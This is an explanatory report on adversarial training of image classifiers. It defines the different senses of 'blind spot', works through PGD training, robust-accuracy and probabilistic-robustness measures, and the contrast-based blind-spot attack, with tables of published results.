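# Blind spots that remain in adversarially trained neural networks

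## Adversarial training and the meanings of "blind spot"

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer the same when its input is altered in small, deliberately chosen ways. For each training example, an attack program looks for an alteration that makes the network err, and the network then learns from the altered version. Researchers developed the method mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and most of what is known about its failures also comes from them. The method helps a great deal, but a network trained this way can still err after a tiny change to certain pictures. People call these remaining weaknesses blind spots, though they have used the term for at least four different things.

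### Scores, loss and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in a colour picture), and outputs a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the prediction is right when the margin is positive. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. This loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

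Training repeatedly computes the gradient of this loss, which is how much a small change in each of the network's weights would change the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, use the same calculus to compute how the loss depends on each pixel, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled them all as ostriches. They called such inputs adversarial examples. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits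 Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering gradient attacks in the same year, and traces attacks on linear spam filters to 2004.

An invisible change can do this much because it acts on every pixel at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calculates the effect for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by an amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. For a picture of 784 pixels and an ε of 0.25, that is 196 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have the same size and a coin toss decides each pixel's direction, the sum typically moves by only about 7 times that size, because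 the sum of random contributions typically grows with the square root of their number. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough around a given input for small changes to add up in the same way.

The attack that followed from this argument, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), shifts every pixel by ε in one step, in whichever direction raises the loss. It made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. Mixing such examples into the training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. But the adversarially trained network remained overconfident on the adversarial examples that still fooled it, with an average confidence of 81.4% in the wrong answer.

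### The budget, the attacker and the datasets

These numbers are meaningful only if there is a limit on the attacker, who could otherwise replace the whole picture. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and the size of a change is measured with a norm. Two norms are common. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any one pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value in an image with 256 brightness levels move by up to 8 levels. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. All inputs within the budget of a given input form its perturbation ball, although under the max norm this region is a box.

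The two norms allow quite different attacks. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by the full 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. This is far above the Euclidean limit of 0.5 that *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of published robust models, uses for such images. But within that Euclidean limit, an attacker could shift a single value by half its range, about sixteen times what the max-norm limit allows. A network trained against the changes allowed under one norm has therefore had no training on much of what the other allows.

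Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute exact gradients. Few real attackers have this much access, but NIST explains that researchers make the assumption to test a system against the worst case.

Four collections of labelled pictures recur in this literature:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training.
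- Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows items of clothing, which are harder to tell apart.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- ImageNet holds more than a million larger photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

The usual max-norm budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A large budget is workable for MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. But even on MNIST, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can tell what that image originally showed.

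### The min-max objective and one training step

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper which appeared at a conference the following year. They wrote the goal as a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts. The inner part is the worst loss that an attacker can cause at one input:

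$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *L* the loss. The perturbation δ may be anything within the budget ε, and this inner maximisation asks for the one that does the most damage. The outer minimisation then looks for weights that make the worst damage *W* as small as possible on average:

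$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over the distribution 𝒟 of inputs and their labels. If this average fell to nearly zero, almost no adversarial examples would remain within the budget for any attack to find.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at the speed that training requires, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ball:

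$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x^{t},\, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the ball. Under the max norm the projection just clips each pixel value to its allowed range. (The 2017 paper prints the gradient at *x*; the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, print it at the current point, as above, and that is how the attack runs.)

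In one training step on CIFAR-10, the program draws a batch of labelled images, starts each image at a random point in its ball, and runs seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, within a budget of 8. A pixel value of 100, for example, can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then clipping holds it at 108 for the last two steps. All 3,072 values in the image change this way at once, each in its own direction. The program then computes the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels, and updates the weights to lower it. It attacks the next batch using the new weights. Each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

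The justification for updating the weights at the perturbed image is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, since the network's loss is not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on the theorem anyway, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

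The choice of attack used in training matters. A network trained with one-step FGSM at these large budgets learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, but showed no robustness against PGD.

The program makes two substitutions in the formula, and most of this subject concerns the failures they allow. It replaces the average over all inputs that could occur with an average over a finite training set, and the worst perturbation in the ball with whichever one PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods would rarely find a much worse perturbation than PGD does, though they conceded that it could not rule out isolated peaks in the loss.

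### Three scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before the attack for which the attack finds an adversarial example.

Suppose a network classifies nine of ten test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The table gives the other two scores under three increasingly strong searches, all with the same budget.

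| | Short PGD attack | Longer attack | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images that it breaks | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Attack success rate | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The tenth image, which the model misclassifies even without an attack, lowers robust accuracy but is not counted in the attack success rate. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, which here is 0.9 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.6.

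All three columns describe the same network. The definition in Stanford's course slides, *Adversarial Learning*, requires the prediction to be right for every allowed perturbation, which only the exact search can check. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with the seven steps used in training, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps.

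Comparing figures from different papers requires the same care. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that another attack on the public release of that network succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified images. The network's clean accuracy was 87.0%, so its robust accuracy under this attack was about 54%, but the paper also notes that twenty-step PGD lowers robust accuracy to below 50%. To make results easier to compare, researchers now mostly report them under AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks.

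Adversarial training has held up better than most other defences. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still describes it as the most reliable defence, and NIST counts it among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, though they reduce clean accuracy and require more computing time. The CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* still show a large gap between clean accuracy (82–94%) and robust accuracy (27–64%).

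### Four uses of "blind spot"

The phrase "blind spot" is as old as the term "adversarial example". In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues wrote that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots", and they used the phrase in the heading of the section that presented their attack. They meant adversarial examples in general, which they pictured as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the problem to training rather than to the network, and wrote of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". No serious defence existed yet, so neither paper used the phrase for the weaknesses that remain after one.

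Zhang and colleagues gave the phrase a narrower meaning, specific to defended networks. Their blind spot is an ordinary input in a region with little training data. People recognise it easily and the network classifies it correctly, but a simple gradient attack can make the network misclassify it with a small perturbation, despite the adversarial training. They were explicit that the blind-spot image is not itself adversarial, whereas Szegedy's blind spot is the altered image that fools the network. For MNIST, they could make blind-spot images just by slightly altering contrast and brightness.

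In a third use, a blind spot is a part of the ball around an input that the training attack misses even though the prediction there is wrong (a vulnerable region), so the network never trains on it. This can happen even when the input is well covered. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) raises the concern that a single attack algorithm may be unable to explore all the possible perturbations in so many dimensions. It proposes training on a distribution of perturbations around each input instead of a single worst-case point.

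The last use of the term is nearly the opposite of the others. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) uses it for cases where an image changes into something a person would call completely different, but the network still confidently makes the same prediction.

Writers conflate these two meanings. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) describes adversarial training as a defence that fills "so-called blind spots" with correctly labelled adversarial samples. This description fits Szegedy's sense, but it is nearly the opposite of Zhang's, in which a blind spot is a place where adversarial training did not help.

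In the rest of this report, "blind spot" means a local weakness that remains after adversarial training, which covers the second and third uses. Where the difference matters, the report uses two narrower terms. An "uncovered input" is a valid, correctly classified input near which adversarial training gave little robustness. A "missed perturbation" is one that is within the budget and causes a misclassification, but that a given attack fails to find. The report does not use "blind spot" for failures to react to large changes.

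### Telling an uncovered input from a missed perturbation

These definitions imply a test for telling uncovered inputs from missed perturbations, though none of the papers spells it out. The tester runs the training attack, with the same budget and number of steps, on a valid test image that the network classifies correctly. If the attack succeeds, the image is an uncovered input, because the attack could find the weakness but training had not made the network robust around this image. If the attack fails, the tester searches harder within the same budget, with more steps, more random starts, other attacks or, where the network is small enough, a complete verifier (a program that either finds an adversarial example or proves there is none). Any adversarial example found this way is a missed perturbation.

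A single PGD run can fail by chance because it starts at a random point, so one should fix the number of restarts before the test. An image can have both problems if the training attack finds one bad region and misses another. It is also worth running the training attack on the training images. If it succeeds about as often there, thin coverage is a poor explanation, and the network may be too small or not trained for long enough.

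Applying the test to the scores that Mądry and colleagues published gives a rough idea of the proportions. On CIFAR-10, the seven-step training attack lowered accuracy by 37.3 points, from 87.3% to 50.0%, and a twenty-step attack lowered it by only another 4.2. On MNIST, the training attack lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, from 98.8% to 93.2%, and a longer attack with twenty restarts lowered it by another 3.9. The training attack therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the known failures on CIFAR-10, but under six tenths on MNIST. Better attacks can only increase the share of failures that the training attack misses, but on CIFAR-10 that share would have to grow a great deal to match the share that the training attack already finds.

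## Why a small average effect can hide a large local one

Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate are all averages over a test set, so they can hide a blind spot, which belongs to a single image. The blind spot often covers only a small part of the perturbation ball around that image, so a tester who averages over perturbations, by adding random noise to the image and counting the errors, can miss it too.

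### Three quantities

For an image *x* and a perturbation δ, let *h*(*x*, δ) be 1 if the network misclassifies the perturbed image and 0 if it does not. Two quantities then describe this one image:

$$a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[h(x,\delta)\big], \qquad w(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} h(x,\delta)$$

For an input *x*, *a*(*x*) is the chance that random noise within the budget causes an error, and *w*(*x*) is 1 if any perturbation within the budget causes one and 0 otherwise. The average of *w*(*x*) over a test set equals one minus the robust accuracy that an exact search would find.

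An average cannot exceed a maximum, so an image with *w*(*x*) = 0 is also safe from random noise. But a small average does not guarantee a small maximum. A network with 99% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images still has 100 images where *w*(*x*) is 1, and one safe image is no evidence about the next. Robust accuracy can even be zero when *a*(*x*) is tiny at every test image.

### A linear score

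The simplest case is the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, with a margin added. Suppose the model's score depends on 3,072 values, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is 1 or −1. The score serves as the margin, and it equals 500ε at some image.

An attacker who moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 3,072ε. This is about six times what the attack needs, so moving every value by a sixth of the budget would already flip the label. If coin tosses decide the directions instead, the total change has a standard deviation of only √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε, which puts the margin nine standard deviations away. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded terms, limits the chance that *d* random signs add up to *t* or more:

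$$P(S \ge t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2d}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{500^2}{2 \times 3072}\right) \approx 2 \times 10^{-18}$$

If a tester tried a billion random perturbations on each of a million such images, the chance of seeing even one error would be at most about 0.2%. Yet every image has an adversarial example well within the budget. Aligned and random changes differ by a factor of 55 for these images and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

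Adversarial training can address this weakness because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. FGSM therefore finds the harmful direction in one step, and training can then shrink the weights.

### A narrow ramp

A second example hides the harmful direction from the gradient as well. Start from a constant margin *m*, fix a pattern *s* of *d* signs, and subtract a penalty that begins only when the perturbation matches the pattern closely:

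$$M(\delta) = m - k\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{s\cdot\delta}{\varepsilon} - 0.8d\right)$$

The product *s*·δ is the sum of the changes to each value, each multiplied by the corresponding sign in the pattern, so *s*·δ/ε ranges from −*d* to *d*. If the perturbation moves every value by the full ε, the penalty begins only when more than 90% of the changes have the same sign as the pattern. By the same inequality, the probability of this happening with random signs is at most exp(−0.32*d*), which for 3,072 values is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁶. The same bound holds for noise drawn uniformly from the whole box.

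An attacker who knows the pattern sets δ = ε*s*. The match is then perfect and the penalty is 0.2*dk*. With *k* = 2*m*/(0.2*d*), the penalty comes to 2*m*, so the margin drops from *m* to −*m* and the label flips. (It has in fact already flipped once 95% of the directions agree.)

The margin is constant off the ramp, so its gradient there is zero. In a two-class network the loss depends only on the margin, so PGD started from a random point computes a gradient of zero and never moves. The image would look perfectly robust under both noise tests and PGD. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks miss adversarial examples because the loss gradient is a poor guide to them.

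The function max(0, *z*) is the ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of image networks, and a single one is enough to build the ramp. The example proves that a network could have such a weakness, but evidence that training produces one has to come from trained networks.

### Flat loss around an image

Many researchers have hoped that flatness, meaning a loss that hardly changes nearby, is a sign of robustness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, examined this idea for ordinarily trained networks. They measured how sharply the loss curves as the weights of the last layer change, and found a formula for this sharpness at a single image:

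$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

Here *w* stands for the weights of the last layer, φ for the features that enter it, and *p*ⱼ for the probability the network gives class *j*. The sum measures how uncertain the network is. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network gives them equal probability and about 0.02 when it gives one of them a probability of 99%, even if that class is wrong.

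Low sharpness provably limits how fast the loss can rise as the image changes, but only locally. Even as sharpness goes to zero, the radius that the proof guarantees grows only to a finite value, which depends on how strongly the features respond to the input.

The loss in their experiments behaved somewhat like the ramp. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and tracked the loss during a PGD attack with very small steps. In the example they plot, the loss rose steadily from the first step at a factor of 0.5. At a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for much of the attack and then rose sharply, at a point that differed from image to image.

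In the type of network that Walter and colleagues analyse, multiplying these weights by a positive number multiplies all the scores by the same amount, which changes the confidence but never which class comes first. The flat and sharp versions therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples. Sharpness is more useful within one network, where images with lower sharpness tended to have wider flat regions around them, but Walter and colleagues found these regions too narrow to prevent label changes. When they tracked sharpness during an attack with a budget of 8/255, it peaked where the prediction changed, then fell almost to zero once the prediction was wrong. The finished adversarial examples lay in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

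### Small average sensitivity, worse class layout

Evidence on an adversarially trained network comes from Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*. (The blind spot in this title is a weakness of ordinary training, so it is yet another use of the phrase.) The study measures the Jacobian *J*, a table of how much each internal feature of the network changes per small change in each input value. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the average response to weak random noise. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each value,

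$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2$$

This is an average over all directions. The response to the worst direction of unit length can be anywhere from the norm divided by √*d* up to the norm itself, and the norm alone does not determine where in that range it falls.

Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 using several methods. One was PGD training with a budget of 4/255. Another, Rajput's own, adds Gaussian noise to the image and penalises changes in the network's internal features. The second measure in the table, a class-layout score, is the average distance between the network's representations of two images of the same class, divided by the average distance between the centres of two classes. Lower values mean tighter, better separated classes.

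| Training | Jacobian norm | Class-layout score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 |
| PGD | 2.99 | 1.353 |
| Rajput's method | 8.08 | 0.904 |

The PGD-trained network had by far the smallest average sensitivity, but it grouped images by class least well. Two images of the same class were on average 35% farther apart than the centres of two classes. The PGD figures are means over three training runs, and the other rows come from one run each.

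Rajput's explanation is that PGD training suppresses the network's response along the attacked direction and leaves its response along other directions unconstrained. A companion paper, *The Matching Principle* (2026), gives the algebra. Suppose training has removed all response to some set of directions, and *q* is orthogonal to all of them. A feature that responds only to *q* passes every test within the set, yet its response to *q* can be arbitrarily large. The paper adds that whether PGD leaves out such directions depends on the algorithm and the data. The two scores in the table do not settle this, because neither shows which directions the network is still sensitive to.

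*The Matching Principle* points out that the Jacobian norm depends on the scale of the features, so some of the elevenfold drop could come from a change in scale. Halving all the features and doubling the next layer's weights would halve the norm without changing any prediction or the class-layout score. Noise also changes the ranking of the layouts. When the images carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the PGD-trained network scores 1.461, better than the ordinary network's 1.584.

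The layout score describes where images lie relative to each other, not how well a network resists attack. A classifier can still separate long, thin classes that lie side by side. Rajput places adversarial robustness outside the study's scope, and the study's table of FGSM results omits the PGD-trained network. Still, the result shows that a network can score very well on average sensitivity and poorly on another measure of the same features, so the Jacobian norm is a weak basis for calling a network robust.

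### Sensitivity to pixels that never varied

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created neglected directions. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels between the original ones, then trained a network on the enlarged images in the ordinary way. Because the inserted pixels never varied, training did not discourage the network from reacting strongly to changes in them.

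Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Resetting only the inserted pixels in the attacked images to their constant value brought accuracy back up to 88.11%. Nearly all the damage had therefore come through the inserted pixels, which clean test images could not test because those pixels have the same value in every clean image.

These coordinates made up most of the input, however. In the main experiment the enlarged image was five times as wide and five times as high, so 24 of every 25 pixels were inserted. An attack that can change every pixel by the same amount will naturally get much of its effect from them. But their number cannot fully explain the result. When the image was four times as wide and high, 15 of every 16 pixels were inserted, yet resetting them restored accuracy only to 12.67%. Bai and colleagues attribute this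 to the first layer, which moves across the image two pixels at a time. With an even enlargement factor, it keeps landing on the same points in the grid of inserted pixels, and they argue that it then learns less well that these pixels should be constant.

The ordinary network already had an accuracy of only 0.07% under PGD, so the experiment does not show that the inserted pixels made a robust network fragile. The 88.11% is not a robust accuracy either, because the attacker did not know about the reset. An attacker who did would have attacked only the original pixels. The researchers offer the reset as a way to locate the weakness and do not claim it is an unbeatable defence. They did not use adversarial training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about it.

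### Probabilistic robustness

If harmful perturbations are so rare, perhaps a network need not resist them all. This is the idea behind probabilistic robustness, which asks only that most perturbations be harmless. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed an early version, which requires that two similar inputs drawn from real-world data give similar outputs with high probability. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, applied the idea to the perturbation ball around each image. They choose a tolerance ρ, for example 1%, and count an image as robust if

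$$a(x) \le \rho$$

The argument for tolerating a small share ρ of errors is that worst-case training gives up clean accuracy to guard against events that may almost never happen. This loss of accuracy has been calculated for two classes of points drawn from round Gaussian distributions, where a perturbation can move a point anywhere within a Euclidean ball of radius ε. The best worst-case classifier must act as if the centre of each class had moved a distance ε towards the other class. The best linear classifier for tolerance ρ allows for a shorter move, chosen so that only a share ρ of the ball lies beyond it.

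This distance is very short in high dimensions, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. With 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 1%, it is about 0.04ε. So the drop in accuracy vanishes as the number of dimensions grows for any fixed tolerance above zero, but not at a tolerance of exactly zero. Robey and colleagues also constructed learning problems in which the probabilistic goal requires no more training examples than ordinary learning, while the worst-case goal can require arbitrarily many.

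For the same geometric reason, lowering the tolerance ρ is a poor way to approach the worst case. In this example, ρ would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰ for the classifier to allow for even half the attacker's budget, which is too small to check by random sampling.

One training method draws random perturbations and minimises the average loss over the worst few. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 93.8% of images correctly, both with and without random noise, compared with about 84% for a PGD-trained network. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 0.71%, while the PGD-trained network still classified 47.07% correctly.

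Even the lead under noise depends on which images are counted. At a tolerance of 1%, Robey and colleagues report that 88.55% of all test images were robust for their network and 82.32% for the PGD-trained one. These shares include images that the network misclassifies even without noise, so higher clean accuracy raises them. Dividing by each network's clean accuracy gives about 94% for theirs and 98% for the PGD-trained one, which reverses the order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider it a flaw to include misclassified images and leave them out in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 models. Robust accuracy and attack success rate differ in the same way, and either approach is defensible if the reader knows which one a figure uses.

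The benchmark's results for one CIFAR-10 architecture show that a noise test can reveal very little. The noise changes each value by up to 0.03, which is about the usual perturbation budget.

| Training | Correct predictions that survive random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 99.12% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 98.67% | 0% |
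| PGD | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The networks' scores differ by two percentage points in the first column and by more than 46 in the second. A tester who saw only the first column would have little reason to suspect that three of the four networks have no resistance to attack. The table also shows that PGD training gave good resistance to noise, while training for noise gave no resistance to attack. From such comparisons, *PRBench* tentatively concludes that separate methods for probabilistic robustness may be largely unnecessary in practice, though they keep more clean accuracy.

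Robustness to random noise and robustness to attack can also conflict. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, changed adversarial training to give less weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss. Compared with PGD training on a CIFAR-10 network, this raised the score under random noise from 95.26% to 95.53% but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%, so choosing between the two networks by noise score would favor the one that is easier to attack.

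The security objection to probabilistic robustness is that attackers do not choose perturbations at random. The linear score and the narrow ramp both satisfy the definition at any tolerance a tester could measure, but an attacker who knows the network's weights can compute the rare perturbations in the ball that defeat them.

Advocates of the probabilistic approach mostly accept this. Mangal and colleagues intended their definition only for non-adversarial settings. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) uses worst-case robustness for security and probabilistic robustness for reliability in benign settings. For a camera affected only by sensor noise, an error rate of 2 in 10¹⁸ would be excellent, but giving up ten points of clean accuracy to achieve it would make little sense.

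Even there, the figure is only as accurate as the assumption about noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) criticizes existing scores for assuming a fixed distribution of perturbations, which testers rarely know. It proposes learning a deliberately pessimistic distribution instead. In the linear example, the tiny error rate depends on the coin tosses being independent. If a camera fault shifted many values together in a direction that matched the weights, the changes would no longer cancel out.

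## Valid inputs that lie far from the training data

Adversarial training perturbs only the images in the training set. Even if the network learned to resist every perturbation of those images within the budget, a new image would usually lie outside all of their perturbation balls, because it needs to differ from each training image by more than the budget in only one pixel. The network is robust there only if the robustness it learned extends that far. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the blind-spot attack, proposed that robustness fades with distance from the training data. Their experiments are the best-known evidence that adversarial training leaves some valid inputs unprotected, though some of the results have a simpler explanation.

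### Distance and attack success

Distance in pixels is a poor guide to how unusual an image is. Moving a digit two pixels sideways changes many pixel values but not what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared images by their features *h*(*x*), the list of numbers that a network computes in one of its later layers. For a test image *x*, they found the *k* training images with the nearest features and averaged the distances:

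$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| h(x) - h(x_{(i)}) \right\|_2$$

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th nearest training image, and they set *k* to 5.

They then attacked correctly classified test images using the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. An attack succeeded if this perturbation was smaller than the budget used in training. To reduce the risk of gradient masking, they started the attack both from a noisy copy of the image and from a uniform grey image.

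On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate tended to rise with distance from the training set, and most successful attacks were on images far from it. The trend was similar when the features came from an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10 it also held for *k* = 10, 100 and 1,000, and a network trained on German traffic signs behaved similarly.

The correlation is consistent with poor coverage, but small margins could also explain it. An unusual picture of a cat is likely to have both few close neighbours in the training set and a small margin, and a small margin makes any image easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues sorted the images by distance alone, so their charts cannot separate the two effects.

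### Three datasets compared

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets by estimating how much each class's test images differ from its training images. They reduced the features to a few dimensions with t-SNE, a method mostly used for plotting high-dimensional data, and fitted a smooth density to each set. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities, which is zero if they are identical. They call this only a rough characterisation.

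| | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 0.1 | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Divergence, adversarially trained features | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.571 |
| Divergence, ordinarily trained features | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| Average distance to training set, normalised | 0.4233 | 0.3993 | 0.6715 |
| Attack success rate | 6.4% | 9.7% | 37.9% |
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 98.2% | 87.0% |

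Across the three datasets, attack success rises with the divergence but does not follow clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify than MNIST but easier to defend, because its data are more concentrated. This is hard to accept because the attacker could change each pixel by only a third as much on Fashion-MNIST as on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues chose the smaller budget because a larger one would have reduced accuracy significantly. Fashion-MNIST is also farther from its training set than MNIST by the normalised distance, whereas their explanation requires it to be closer. CIFAR-10 is worst on every measure, but its divergence falls by a factor of four when the features come from an ordinary network. With only three datasets, many other differences between them could produce the same ranking.

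One such difference is the distribution of pixel values. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give an example with images whose pixels are uniformly random between 0 and 1. If the class depends on whether one particular pixel exceeds 0.5, a perfect classifier is vulnerable on a share 2ε of the images, which is about 6% at a budget of 8/255. If it depends on whether the average of all pixels exceeds 0.5, the share is at least

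$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

For *d* = 3,072 values and the same budget, that is more than 91%. The average of so many random values is nearly always close to 0.5, so an attacker can push it across 0.5 by shifting every pixel slightly. Both problems allow perfect clean accuracy, and the results hold for any amount of training data.

Ding and colleagues saw a similar effect on real digits. They rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white and trained a network with a method that proves an upper limit on its error under attack. The limit was 3.00% on the rounded digits, but the same method gave a limit of 37.70% on the original ones. The two training sets were the same size, and their digits looked almost the same.

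### The blind-spot attack

A more direct test is to move the images away from the training data deliberately. Zhang and colleagues did this by changing every pixel in the same way:

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

A factor α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the whole image. The researchers checked that the network still classified each new image *x*′ correctly, and then attacked it as if it were an ordinary test image. The perturbation is the difference between *x*′ and the attacked image, so the change in contrast does not count towards the budget.

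Their pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. On the scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel of brightness *u* becomes

$$u' = \alpha u + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \beta$$

With α = 0.7 and β = 0, for example, the black background becomes 0.15 and the white ink 0.85. Raising β to 0.15 changes these values to 0.30 and 1.00. The table lists the results for the MNIST network.

| α | β | Background and ink | Clean accuracy | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3α |
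|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.00, 1.00 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05, 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10, 1.00 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10, 0.90 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20, 1.00 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15, 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30, 1.00 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Clean accuracy hardly moves, while attack success rises from under 10% to almost 100%.

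Lower contrast brings black and white closer together, so a fixed budget of 0.3 covers more of the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted successes within a smaller budget of αε, shown in the last column. If the network undid the rescaling and clipped the result to the valid range, an attacker with this budget could do no more than an attacker with the full budget on the original image. The success rate would then stay at 9.70%, so any excess in the last column comes from how the network responds to contrast and brightness.

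For the mildest change, α = 0.9 and β = 0, the criterion lowers the success rate from 75.20% to 15.20%, so most of the successful attacks used perturbations between 0.27 and 0.30. The criterion makes no difference at α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, where 99.95% of the attacks succeed even with a budget of 0.21.

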